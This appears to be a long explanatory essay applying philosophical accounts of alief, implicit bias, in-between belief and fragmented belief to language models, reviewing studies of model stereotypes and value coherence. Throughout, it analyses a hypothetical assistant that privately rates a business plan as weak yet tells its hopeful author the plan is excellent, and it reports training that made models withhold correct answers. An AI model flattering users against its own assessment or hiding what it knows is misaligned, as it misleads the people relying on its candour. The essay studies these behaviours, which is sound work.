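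In Gendler's cases, a person firmly believes one thing but reacts as if the opposite were true. The models had no such belief, since none of the six dominated their answers before training, and Wu and colleagues did not train them to say one thing while reacting in line with another. An assistant trained extensively to say it values honesty might keep saying so while its reactions changed.

An alief also needs a cue, and the instilled beliefs hardly depended on one. When Wu and colleagues subtracted the score that each reply received in Llama-3.1-8B after a neutral prompt, "Say something," the shift fell from over 20 points to 6.1 and no longer favoured the trained belief in particular. The model had learned something more like a general view of itself than a reaction to certain situations.

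Finally, Wu and colleagues did not test how the models responded to contrary evidence. An alief and a belief should differ most clearly in that response, on both Gendler's account and Mandelbaum's suggested defence of it.

Some evidence from other studies points the other way. When Han and colleagues instructed models to be agreeable, the models described themselves as more agreeable but hardly gave way to users more often. This may be because a model learns more from producing replies as its own than from reading a description. Wu and colleagues found some support for this when they presented the same sentences as examples on a therapy worksheet, which reduced the spread in Llama-3.1-8B from 22.0 points to 11.2. Descriptions can still affect behaviour, however. When Wu and colleagues put the belief in the prompt, as a statement or a character sketch and sometimes with sample replies, the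 effects reappeared in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model.

### The flattering assistant and how to retrain it

If the assistant's flattery comes from an alief, the assistant does believe that honesty comes first and that the business plan is weak, but the evident hope of the plan's author triggers a practised response that neither belief prevents. The low score can appear in the reasoning because the assistant is not yet replying to her there, so its habit of replying warmly has less influence.

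Alief explains a quick compliment well, but a page of praise less well. A reply praising the plan's pricing and choice of market draws on the details of this particular plan, so Mandelbaum's two arguments about the poisoned bottle apply to it as well. An association could prompt a warm opening, but the model would have to use its understanding of the plan to write the rest. Glüer and Wikforss raise a related problem for explanations of human action. They argue that if alief is different enough from belief, the behaviour it explains no longer looks intentional. This matters here because writing a detailed, favourable review is usually intentional, whereas shuddering on a glass bridge may not be.

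When flattery does come from an alief, giving the assistant better reasons to be honest would be the wrong remedy, because it already accepts that it should be honest. Gendler thinks aliefs change when new associations replace old ones, and she takes from Aristotle the idea that people become brave by doing brave things. For a developer, that means training the model on many exchanges in which a hopeful author receives a kind and candid answer. A user has a quicker option, which is to remove the cue. Gendler doubts that she could cross a glass bridge just to catch a train unless she closed her eyes, and a user could similarly present their own plan as a stranger's.

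The retraining could have side effects. Wu and colleagues' training data contained no factual quizzes, yet it made some models withhold correct answers they could have given. If a developer's examples of candour came from writers who despised the plans they were reviewing, the model might learn contempt for its users along with candour. Wu and colleagues recommend checking first-person training data for the beliefs it expresses as well as for its content.

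## Implicit attitudes: what the debate in psychology says about model associations

Indirect tests, which infer an attitude without asking about it, provide the evidence that people's automatic reactions can change while their stated opinions stay the same. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about what the best known of these, the Implicit Association Test (IAT), measures. Their dispute now extends to AI, because researchers have adapted the test for language models and found that models that reject stereotypes when asked about them reproduce the same stereotypes in other tasks.

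### How the test works

A person taking the IAT uses two keys to sort words or pictures as quickly as possible. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) used it to study attitudes to Straattaal, an urban street variety of Dutch with many words from migrants' languages. In one part, participants pressed the same key for Straattaal words, such as "doekoe" (money), and for names that suggest a migration background, such as Samira. They pressed the other key for Standard Dutch words and names such as Thomas. Another part swapped the names, so that "doekoe" shared a key with Thomas. Every item has a correct key, so participants can't use the keys to give an opinion, and an association shows only in their speed and mistakes.

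The score compares the two arrangements:

*D* = (mean time with the unexpected pairing − mean time with the expected pairing) / standard deviation of the response times

If someone averages 900 milliseconds with the unexpected pairing and 700 with the expected one, and her standard deviation is 400, her score is 0.5. Oldenhof and colleagues discarded responses faster than 400 milliseconds or slower than 10 seconds, and added 600 milliseconds for each mistake. Scores can range from −2 to 2. Their 83 participants averaged 0.99, which indicates a strong association between Straattaal and migrants.

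### How well scores predict behaviour

Longitudinal studies have found that people's scores on implicit measures correlate only weakly with their own scores days, weeks or months later. This instability limits what a single score can predict. If scores from two sittings correlated at 0.5, a score from one sitting would correlate with behavior at only about 0.7 (the square root of 0.5), even if a person's long-run average predicted her behavior perfectly.

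Many critics think the real link is far weaker. Oswald and colleagues concluded from a 2013 meta-analysis that the IAT gives little insight into who will discriminate against whom, and no more than explicit measures do. A contributor to The Brains Blog's *What can we learn from the Implicit Association Test?* replies that the link depends heavily on the person and the context, and that tests might predict better if they targeted specific associations in specific situations. In a 2019 meta-analysis, Kurdi and colleagues found that results varied widely, and suggested asking when implicit measures and behaviour correlate instead of whether they do.

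A weak link between scores and behavior also gives little reason to expect that lowering someone's score will change how she acts. An experimenter has to measure how people treat others to find out whether a procedure like Olson and Fazio's makes them fairer.

### Rival views of what the test measures

On the simplest view, a score on an implicit attitude test measures the strength of an association between two concepts. An association is neither true nor false, so someone can associate "flower" with "pleasant" without being committed to any claim. Gendler's concept of alief combines an association with a feeling and a readiness to act.

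Mandelbaum argued in 2016 that implicit attitudes are unconscious beliefs. On this view, a person who sincerely says that all races are equal, but whose score suggests otherwise, may believe both that they are equal and that they are not. Levy (2015) took an intermediate position, calling implicit attitudes "patchy endorsements" that have enough structure to be true or false and to support some inferences, but respond to reasons too unevenly to count as beliefs. This patchiness might arise because the information behind the attitudes is available in some contexts and not in others, as on the fragmented-belief account.

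Machery (2016) denies that people have a second, hidden attitude. He treats an attitude as a trait, somewhat like courage. On his view, a person's attitude to a group is her overall tendency to respond well or badly to it. Associations, beliefs and emotions can all contribute, so an IAT score would measure one contributor to the attitude.

Payne and colleagues (2017) argue that much of what the test measures reflects situations. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, describe a related view that people automatically learn which groups and qualities occur together around them, whatever they believe. This could explain why individual scores are unstable. If a person's surroundings affect which associations come to mind, her score may change from day to day while the average for everyone who shares those surroundings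 hardly changes.

### Argument and repeated pairing

If the states behind the scores are associations, repeated pairing should change them but argument should not, whereas beliefs should respond to argument. Some philosophers therefore cite experiments in which reasoning seems to reduce bias as evidence against the associative view. Byrd (2019), in *What we can and can't infer about implicit bias from debiasing experiments*, finds philosophical and empirical problems with this kind of argument. He concludes that implicit bias seems to be associative but isn't necessarily unreflective.

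The two treatments are hard to separate. An argument against a stereotype usually mentions the group alongside good qualities, so it also pairs them. Repeated pairings can also serve as evidence, since a person who keeps seeing a group with pleasant words might draw a conclusion about the group. A better test would use a sentence like "It is false that nurses are careless", which pairs nurses with carelessness while denying the link. If hearing it repeatedly made people slower to sort nurses with "careful", that would favour association, and the opposite result would favour belief. Rozin's "not sodium cyanide" label had the same structure, and the word affected people more than the denial did, though Mandelbaum disputes that an association explains the result.

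With a language model, the experimenter also has to present the argument and the pairings either both in the prompt or both in training. An argument in a prompt affects one conversation, whereas training on pairings changes the parameters, so a larger effect from the pairings might be due to the training and not to the attitude being associative.

### Word associations and decisions in models

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) presented the best-known adaptation of the IAT for models in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. They first reported that GPT-4 appeared unbiased on a benchmark of ambiguous questions about members of different groups, correctly answering 98 percent of them by saying that it had too little information. They then gave two new tests to eight models, all now several generations old, including GPT-4 and two Claude 3 models.

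The first, the LLM Word Association Test, gives a model a shuffled list of words and asks it to write one of two names or labels after each. In one example, GPT-4 had to choose between "girl" and "boy" for 14 school subjects. It gave "girl" five humanities subjects and two sciences, and "boy" the reverse. The score adds the stereotypical share of each label's words and subtracts 1:

bias = 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 ≈ 0.43

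A score of 0 means no overall lean, and 1 means a complete stereotype. GPT-4 scored 1 in another example by assigning all eight unpleasant words to "black" and all eight pleasant words to "white".

In the second, the LLM Relative Decision Test, the model chooses between people. It writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple running one workshop on weddings and one on management, and suggests who should lead each. GPT-4 tended to assign the wedding workshop to Julia. The model was also more likely to recommend a Black candidate for a secretarial job and a White candidate for an executive one.

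On each test, the models as a group showed a bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. The decisions were less biased than the word pairings. The average word score was about 0.42 standard deviations from neutral and the average decision about 0.22, calculated by dividing the reported *t* statistics by the square root of the number of responses. Larger models tended to have more stereotyped word associations, but size made no clear difference to decisions.

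*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, also tested whether GPT-4's word scores predicted its decisions. Each one-point rise in the score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. But GPT-4 did both tasks in a single prompt, so its list of pairings was in the context window when it made the decision. It may have given Ben the management workshop to stay consistent with having just written "Ben" after "office". The result therefore doesn't show that a word score from one conversation predicts a decision in another.

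The format of the question also affects the results. In the earlier version, Bai and colleagues also asked GPT-4 yes or no questions about one person at a time, and found less bias. When asked about female students, it agreed 91 percent of the time for studying science and 100 percent for studying the humanities. The benchmark on which GPT-4 did so well also let it answer that it couldn't tell, an option missing from the word test. Mahajan and colleagues' work on stated and chosen values shows how much such an option can alter results. GPT-4 also wrote each list in one reply, so a slight lean in its first few pairings could have carried through the rest. Neither the missing option nor the single reply explains why the lean is so consistently towards the stereotype, since a model forced to choose could choose at random.

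*Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) reports the same contrast in other models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B, which showed little stereotyping when asked directly but a good deal in their associations. Post-training may increase this contrast. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that training models to follow human values strengthened stereotypes in word association tasks, which they attribute to reduced awareness of race. If a model doesn't treat "black" in a list of words as referring to people, it has no reason to apply its stated opposition to racism. Its pairings would then come from failing to recognise that the word refers to people, and would not require an attitude that conflicts with what it says.

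### Reasoning length in place of reaction time

The word test leaves out the central feature of the IAT, the comparison of speeds. In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee and Lai (2025) replaced reaction time with the number of tokens a model writes in its reasoning. They told a model always to categorise men as related to career and women as related to family, or the other way round, and then asked it to categorise a name such as Steve. As in the IAT, each item had a correct answer. They ran ten such tests on five models and varied the wording in 20 ways.

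Four of the five models usually reasoned for longer when the rule went against the stereotype. OpenAI's o3-mini used 53 percent more tokens on average in those cases. The fifth model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did the same on the tests about flowers and insects, musical instruments and weapons, and young and old people, but on the race and gender tests it reasoned for longer when the rule agreed with the stereotype. It also refused 21 percent of all prompts, and 84 percent of those refusals came when the rule agreed with the stereotype. Most of o3-mini's refusals came when the rule went against it.

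Reasoning length is a poor substitute for reaction time. People taking the IAT must answer quickly, which limits how much they can reflect, while Lee and Lai's models could reason for as long as they needed, and the measure is the length of that reasoning. An association might lengthen the reasoning by making the required answer harder to reach, but a model might also write more because it is checking an odd instruction, such as one to put all men under "family". Lee and Lai examined the content of the reasoning and found no ready explanation for the differences. They also found that Claude's reasoning often named the IAT and that 88 percent of it discussed the task's relevance to bias, which matters because someone who recognises a test of prejudice is no longer taking it in the usual way.

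Lee and Lai suggest repeating the test with a strict limit on reasoning. In *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (2026), Cohen and Kincaid use a measure that doesn't depend on length. They give GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a sorting rule and test whether the models follow it less reliably when it conflicts with an association. They analyse refusals separately so that they don't count as mistakes.

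### What would make a measure implicit

The word "implicit" can describe a measure or a mental process, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias*. In one sense, a measure is implicit if it gives people little opportunity to introspect or answer strategically. The word association test is at least indirect, since researchers don't ask the model for its opinion of anyone, but it doesn't follow that the process behind the answer is automatic.

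Oldenhof and colleagues checked this by giving the word test to 40 Dutch speakers, who scored 0.84 on average. Of the 160 completed tests, 100 were entirely stereotypical. Oldenhof and colleagues think participants may have noticed the two kinds of word and sorted them by a deliberate rule. If so, the test measures explicit attitudes indirectly when people take it, and it's hard to see why it should measure implicit ones when models take it.

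Their results for models point the same way, though less clearly. Across seven models, scores on the word test correlated at 0.58 with the models' direct ratings of how strongly Straattaal suggests a migration background. People's IAT scores correlated with their own ratings at only 0.19. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest that the two measures may draw on the same learned associations in models, whereas in people they draw on partly separate processes. But the human correlation is across individuals, while the model correlation is across combinations of a model and an instruction, such as one to answer as a Straattaal speaker. An instruction that shifts both measures would raise the correlation. Straattaal also developed among migrants in Dutch cities, so some of what the test detects may be knowledge of that history.

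A model answers a word association prompt by the same process it uses for every other prompt, and nothing in that process corresponds to a person's hurried keypress before they have had time to think. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) uses nearly the same prompt to measure behaviour, which it compares with what models report about themselves. Responses that another study treats as signs of an underlying bias therefore count as ordinary behaviour in this one.

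Resistance to control is one property of implicit attitudes that could carry over from people to models. An association would be implicit in this sense if it kept affecting a model's answers even when the model had a reason and an opportunity to override it. Apsel and Jones tested something close to this by comparing word association scores on 15 stereotypes with and without a chain of thought. With reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.1's average score fell from 0.59 to 0.18. Scores dropped similarly from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to o3, but these are different models, so reasoning may not be the only cause. Scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 hardly changed.

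Reasoning doesn't weaken every association. Apsel and Jones also tested words such as "restore", which usually appears near good things, and "cause", which usually appears near bad ones. When asked directly, the models rated the two kinds of word about equally pleasant, but they tended to match words like "restore" with pleasant words and words like "cause" with unpleasant ones. Reasoning made no significant difference. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning brings in values that training has emphasised. Nobody trains a model to avoid associating "cause" with unpleasant words, so it has no reason to resist doing so. The fact that the association persists is therefore weak evidence that the model couldn't have resisted it.

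Studies that ask models to review their own answers have had mixed results. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in its word associations when asked the question in the title. When Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to check its own responses, it mostly failed to find bias. The difference may be partly because "Could you be wrong?" implies that something is wrong. A stricter test of control would be to tell the model in advance to avoid stereotypes and measure how much of the bias score remained.

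### What the rival views imply for models

If word scores measure associations, they are weak evidence of what a model believes. Apsel and Jones note that much simpler programs, which represent words by the other words that appear near them, also show associations like those the IAT finds in people. A model might likewise pair "Julia" with "wedding" because the words often occur together in its training text, while its rejection of sexism expresses a real belief. There is a say-do gap only when the association affects something the model does for or to someone, such as choosing who leads a workshop.

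The unconscious-belief view is more demanding because a model that rejects a stereotype and also reproduces it would have contradictory beliefs and should be able to reason from both. GPT-4's choice of Ben for the management workshop might be an inference from a belief about men, but a link between male names and management would explain it equally well. Better evidence of belief would be a conclusion that takes several steps to infer from the stereotype and that no familiar pairing of words supports.

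Patchy endorsement seems to fit Apsel and Jones's uneven results. Across their models, reasoning had its largest effect on the link between race and guilt, and no detectable effect on associations with skin tone or body weight. Apsel and Jones offer the simpler explanation that words like "dark" and "thin" have many uses unconnected with people. A model that reads them in those senses has no stereotype to correct.

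On Machery's view, GPT-4's attitude to race would be its overall tendency across direct questions, word pairings, hiring decisions and much else. No single score could establish that tendency, so there is no point in asking whether the benchmark or the word test reveals the model's real attitude. Weak correlations between tests would also be unsurprising, because each test would depend on a different mixture of the underlying states.

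The situational view has some of the best support from models, because their scores depend heavily on the prompt. When Oldenhof and colleagues named the language varieties and ethnic groups explicitly, word scores rose by 0.36 on a scale from −1 to 1. Telling the models to answer as a Straattaal speaker lowered the scores. But the situation can't explain everything, because scores also depend on the model. On the same set of prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.87 and Qwen3-30B only 0.05.

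The same is probably true of flattery. A hopeful message may make praise more likely in almost any assistant, while the size of the effect depends on how its developer trained it. To measure that effect, a researcher could use a task with correct answers, as the IAT does. She could tell a model to label messages from hopeful authors "flaw" and messages from indifferent ones "merit", then swap the labels and compare the mistakes. If the model made more mistakes with the first rule, it would associate hopeful authors with praise and be unable to fully override that association when told to.

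## In-between belief: when neither "believes" nor "does not believe" is right

Even if a test showed that a model associates hopeful authors with praise, someone might still ask whether the model believes that honesty comes first. Schwitzgebel thinks questions like this sometimes have no yes-or-no answer. He argues in *In-Between Believing* (2001) that such "in-between" states of belief are common.

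### Matching a stereotype

Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002) sets out the theory behind this idea. On this theory, a person believes something if they match the stereotype for that belief closely enough and in the right respects. The stereotype is a cluster of dispositions to act, feel and think in certain ways. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle, whose work inspired the theory, described someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. She tells people so and draws conclusions from it, and she also skates warily, shudders and imagines accidents.

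A believer can lack part of the stereotype for a reason unrelated to the belief. A skater who knows that the ice is thin might say nothing because he would enjoy watching the others fall in. Schwitzgebel calls such a reason an excusing condition, since it explains the skater's silence without casting doubt on his belief. But excuses must have limits, or we could ascribe any belief to anyone. Some people will therefore match only part of the stereotype with no excuse for the rest, and no sharp line separates them from full believers.

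Schwitzgebel's main example is Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent. But when she looks around a new class, the Black students never look bright to her. She is more surprised by an insightful comment if a Black student makes it, and the bias affects her grading. She may know all this about herself and try to correct it.

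Schwitzgebel compares Juliet to his computer, which is almost always stable but often unstable after a print job. A careful description of the computer would include when it crashes. A simple answer may still be enough for a particular purpose. If we only want to know which side Juliet will take in a debate, we can say that she believes in equality. If one Black student is advising another about whether to take Juliet's class, it is fair to say that Juliet doesn't believe in it.

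Gendler would say that Juliet believes in equality and has a racist alief. Schwitzgebel replies that Juliet's dispositions don't divide neatly into reasoned and automatic ones. Her biased dispositions include judgments, such as which job applicant is more capable, and her egalitarian dispositions include gut reactions, such as shock at a racist remark. He also thinks we ascribe beliefs mainly to capture a person's general stance towards the world. If he had to choose, he would sooner say that Juliet holds the racist belief than the egalitarian one.

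### Why in-between belief is not a credence of 0.5

It is tempting to treat an in-between believer as someone who is unsure, with a credence (degree of belief) of about 0.5. Bets show the difference. Imagine a ticket that pays £1 if a certain claim is true. An uncertain agent with a credence of 0.5 values the ticket at 50p in every situation. A split agent acts as if the claim is almost certainly true in half of its situations, where it values the ticket at 95p, and as if it is almost certainly false in the other half, where it values the ticket at 5p. The split agent's average is the same:

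(0.95 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.5

But the two agents behave differently. If someone offers them the ticket for 80p, the uncertain agent always refuses, while the split agent buys it half the time. A trader could also exploit the split agent by buying a ticket from it for 20p in one kind of situation and selling it back for 80p in the other, making 60p whether or not the claim is true. This wouldn't work with the uncertain agent, which won't sell for less than 50p or buy for more.

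In *"In-Between Believing" and Degrees of Belief*, Rowbottom (2007) defends degrees of belief against Schwitzgebel, suggesting that an in-between believer may simply have a credence that is very sensitive to context. This works for the split agent, since a credence of 0.95 in some situations and 0.05 in others fully describes how it bets, but it works less well for Juliet. Schwitzgebel asks what her credence is while she is mowing the lawn and not thinking about race. She can also show both sides at once, as when she agrees with the conclusion of a Black student's essay on intellectual equality but undervalues the essay. A single credence at that moment can't fit both her agreement and the grade she gives.

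### One number behind sixteen answers

A researcher can ask a language model about the same matter in many ways and check whether one degree of belief fits all the answers. Smolin and Wilder did this with nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

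Each domain had 500 cases, and each model gave 16 outputs per case. Three were reports of probability: a number, a choice among five ranges and a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. One left the standard for deciding to the model. The remaining 12 presented four standards in three ways each. For example, a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise is worth taking when

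4*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 0.2

where *p* is the probability of disease. An instruction to screen anyone with at least a 20 percent chance of disease sets the same standard, and so does a statement that missing a case is four times as bad as a false alarm.

Smolin and Wilder then fitted a single hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, to each model's outputs on each case. They interpret *z* as the model's degree of belief. For each decision, they assumed that

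logit P(yes) = α + β · logit(*z*)

where logit(*x*) = log(*x* / (1 − *x*)). For a given decision prompt, α sets how readily the model says yes, and β, which has to be positive, sets how strongly its answer depends on *z*.

To test the fit, they estimated *z* from the three probability reports alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions on new cases, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions with a concordance index, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. Highly capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions explained 60 to 90 percent of the variance in their outputs. Less capable models did much worse. For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90 percent of the predictive performance of all the other outputs combined.

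In the check most relevant to in-between belief, Smolin and Wilder gave each case a second hidden number. If a model's reports followed one assessment of a patient and its decisions followed another, two numbers should predict its outputs better than one. In all 27 combinations of model and domain, one number predicted them almost exactly as well as two. Capable models therefore seem to have fairly unified beliefs on such questions. Their beliefs may be uncertain, but their reports and decisions express roughly the same uncertainty.

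This test could miss some mismatches between a model's reports and its decisions. If a model always reported half the probability that its decisions implied, its reports would still put the patients in the right order, and α and β would absorb most of the discrepancy. Smolin and Wilder partly address this by estimating the value of *z* at which a model switches from no to yes. Of the three models they plotted, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the standards in its instructions. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the decision was framed as a bet.

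The prompts also told the models to reason before answering, so the test covers only considered answers to direct questions. Juliet might pass such a test, because her bias appears when she is grading, hiring or chatting to a cashier and nobody has asked for her views on race.

### Why this does not settle the matter for values

A degree of belief that a patient has kidney disease concerns a fact about the patient, whereas how bad it would be to miss the disease is a value judgment. For 12 of the 13 decisions, the prompt specified that judgment by giving a threshold, a payoff or how bad one error was relative to another. The experiment therefore mostly tested whether models could apply someone else's priorities to their own estimates.

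Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, separate what a model believes from how it weighs errors. They ask a model for its probabilities and its choice, then work out what weight on each kind of error would best explain the choice. A model could have a single clear belief about each patient and still weigh a missed case differently from one conversation to the next. Values also seem harder to measure consistently. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* compared three ways of extracting a model's values and found that the values correlated only weakly with the model's preferred actions under all three.

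### Rankings that reverse

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) looked for inconsistency in models' preferences, in response to a claim by Mazeika and colleagues that language models have coherent values, and that these become more coherent as models grow. Ajayi and colleagues took 100 outcomes from that earlier work and turned each into a "ladder" of seven versions, from worst to best. In one ladder, a person feels happy for ten minutes, with versions ranging from a faint flicker of contentment to the most intense happiness of their life.

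Ajayi and colleagues tested 16 model configurations, and for 15 of them they reported how often the model could tell which version was better. When two versions from the same ladder were the options, these 15 chose the higher one 97.3 percent of the time on average. Ajayi and colleagues also had all 16 choose between each version and 30 fixed alternatives, such as saving one alligator from death. A model that prefers mild happiness to saving the alligator should also prefer greater happiness to saving it. The chance of choosing the ladder option should therefore never fall as the ladder rises:

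*p*₁ ≤ *p*₂ ≤ … ≤ *p*₇

On average, only 59.5 percent of these seven-point curves passed. The slides for *Incoherent Values?* show a failure by GLM-4.5 Hybrid. The model was less likely to choose "a human is happy" over the alligator than to choose the milder happiness one step down, and it also became less likely to choose happiness at the top step.

A failure of this kind can produce a cycle. If a model prefers happiness to mild happiness, mild happiness to the alligator's life, and the alligator's life to happiness, it is misleading to say either that it values happiness above the alligator's life or that it doesn't. This looks like an in-between case of valuing. But Schwitzgebel's careful description of the computer includes the conditions under which it crashes, whereas nobody has identified the conditions under which these rankings reverse. Without a pattern, the reversals might be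 unstable answers to close or unfamiliar comparisons.

The pass rate is also hard to interpret, because a curve fails if it dips slightly at any point but passes if it is completely flat, as it would be for a model that always chose the alligator. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1 percent, but only 58 percent of its comparisons showed a statistically significant trend, the lowest share of any configuration. GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning passed only 25.3 percent of the time, yet 86.1 percent of its comparisons showed such a trend. Some of the apparent coherence may therefore be indifference to how good the ladder option is.

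This also complicates the finding that reasoning makes models more coherent. Reasoning raised the pass rate in five of the six models tested with and without it, by 17 to 33 percentage points in the three GPT-5.4 models. But it also made significant trends less common in all three, so flatter curves may account for part of the gain. Size made no consistent difference, since GPT-5.4 Mini passed more often than the full GPT-5.4 with or without reasoning.

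Ajayi and colleagues found the most reversals on personal freedom and religion, and suggest that models may be reproducing real disagreements in their training text. If so, those disagreements would help explain a model's mixed dispositions. But only four ladders covered these two topics, and only one of the four was on religion.

The contrast between beliefs and values is also smaller than it appears. Ajayi and colleagues fitted a simple equation in which an option's place on the ladder raised or lowered its appeal. The equation ranked held-out choices correctly about 92 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent when the places were shuffled. So one number per option predicts a model's preferences well too, even though they contain reversals. Smolin and Wilder didn't look for similar reversals in beliefs, because their equation assumes that a higher *z* always makes yes more likely.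 A stricter test might find some.

### Whether the account explains anything

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, object that listing someone's dispositions doesn't explain why she has them. They think believing something means storing a sentence-like mental representation of it. On their view, Juliet stores an egalitarian belief and a racist one separately. She uses the egalitarian one when she speaks and plans, while the racist one drives less deliberate behaviour, such as crossing the street to avoid someone. Having two separate beliefs explains why her behaviour varies, which the label "in-between" does not.

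Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also argue that some cases seem in-between only because we know too little about them. Suppose a man gradually loses the ability to recall an acquaintance's name over his lifetime. Schwitzgebel sees no clear point at which he stops believing that this is her name. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would test whether he still recognises the name when he hears it. If he does, in their view, he still has the belief but has trouble retrieving it.

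Schwitzgebel replies that saying Juliet believes in both equality and inequality only causes confusion until we add when she acts on each, and by then we have given the in-between description. In a blog post, *dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016), he also considers conceding that stored representations may implement the dispositions. They could then explain how someone comes to have a pattern of dispositions, and the pattern itself could still be the belief.

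Schwitzgebel's main reply, in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023), is that his opponents assume too much about how minds store information. Someone who knows there are eight planets also seems to know that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on, and it is unclear which of these facts she has stored. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think response times could help answer this, because inferring something takes longer than retrieving it. Schwitzgebel prefers a theory that doesn't depend on the answer.

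This caution is useful with language models because researchers only partly understand their internal organisation. We can describe when a model flatters people without knowing how it stores a commitment to honesty, but a developer who wants to stop the flattery needs to know what causes it. One model might flatter because it generally tends to praise people, and another because it fails to use its own low assessment of a plan when it writes to the plan's author. The two models could have identical dispositions in conversation and still need different retraining. Schwitzgebel could count a model's response to retraining as a further disposition, but the developer would still have to discover it.

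### What the flattering assistant believes and values

For the assistant that praises a weak business plan, Schwitzgebel's account gives one answer for its belief about the plan and another for its values. The assistant scores the plan 3 out of 10. Suppose it would also advise a bank not to lend money on the basis of the plan. It tells the author that the plan is excellent, but its tendency to please her can excuse this, much as the skater's malice excuses his silence about the ice. If the assistant has beliefs at all, it believes that the plan is weak.

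The same excuse doesn't work for the claim that honesty matters more to the assistant than pleasing people. Putting honesty first includes not choosing what to tell people out of an urge to please them. The assistant lacks this central disposition, though it has some of the others: it endorses honesty when asked and grades the plan candidly in its reasoning. It is therefore in between valuing honesty more than pleasing people and not doing so.

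How often the assistant flatters people matters too. If it flattered one hopeful author in a thousand, we could reasonably say that it puts honesty first and occasionally lapses, but if it flattered nearly all of them, its claim to put honesty first would count for little. Although no exact rate separates these cases, users can still give a simple answer that suits their purpose. For a founder about to paste in her own plan, the useful answer is that the assistant doesn't put honesty first. An investor asking about the same plan might reasonably say that it does.

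## Fragmented belief: information available in one context and not in another

An assistant that is candid with an investor and flatters a founder may be using different information in the two conversations. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), the philosopher David Lewis gave an example of fragmented belief from his own life. He believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, that the railway ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees, so at least one of these beliefs had to be false.

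In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan (2021) imagines Lewis being asked the way north. On the street, he points across it. On the train, he points along the tracks. Egan argues that no single picture of the town, not even a contradictory one, explains both responses. Someone who thought Princeton was geometrically impossible might give up or choose directions at random, but Lewis is confident in both places. He acts as if he had two maps, each internally consistent. On one, the street and the railway both run east–west, and on the other they both run north–south. Both maps show them as parallel, so that belief guides him wherever he is.

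Each map is a fragment, a body of information that guides someone in some situations but not in others. A fragment can also lack something the person knows. One of Egan's friends was watching a film when the power went out, so the friend went upstairs to check email on the computer. The friend knew that computers need electricity but didn't use this knowledge when deciding what to do.

Fragmentation can explain deliberate, goal-directed actions such as going upstairs to read email, so it might also explain the detailed, favourable review that is hard to explain as an alief.

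### Access tables

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, compare an ordinary phone book with one that lists the same entries by number. The two books contain the same information, but only the second is much use to someone who has a number and wants a name. Human memory has similar limits. In their example, Jack can immediately say that Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H, but he can't think of her name when asked who lives in 23-H.

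They record such limits in an access table. Each row pairs an elicitation condition, which is a situation in which someone has to answer or choose, with the information immediately available to them in that situation. A table for Lewis might look like this:

| Elicitation condition | Information available |
|---|---|
| Finding north on Nassau Street | The street and the railway both run east–west |
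| Finding north on the train | The street and the railway both run north–south |
| Walking from one to the other | The street and the railway are parallel |

The table predicts what Lewis will do only if we also know what he wants. Elga and Rayo prefer to put degrees of belief in the rows, so that a rational agent in row *r* chooses the action *a* with the highest

expected value = Σ *P*ᵣ(*w*) · *U*(*a*, *w*)

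Here *P*ᵣ(*w*) is the probability that row *r* gives to a possible state of the world *w*, *U*(*a*, *w*) is how good action *a* would be in that state, and the sum is over all states. The table for the split agent with the £1 ticket would have two rows, one with a probability of 0.95 and the other with 0.05.

The simpler description, that such people hold contradictory beliefs, leaves out which information they use for which task. Elga and Rayo show this with an imagined witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of police line-ups, yet helps a sketch artist draw a fat, beardless face. A second witness does the reverse. Both have contradictory beliefs about the beard, and only the table distinguishes them.

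The conditions may have to include the task as well as the surroundings. Egan adapts an example from Robert Stalnaker about a chess player who makes excellent moves while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice about their own games. He does both in the same room at the same time, so his location can't determine which information he uses. Something similar would have to be true of an assistant that writes a private score and a public compliment in one conversation. Its table might be:

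| Elicitation condition | Available about honesty | Available about the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about honesty | It matters more than pleasing people | Nothing yet |
| Reviewing the plan in private | It matters more than pleasing people | The plan is weak |
| Answering its author | Nothing relevant | Nothing about its weakness |

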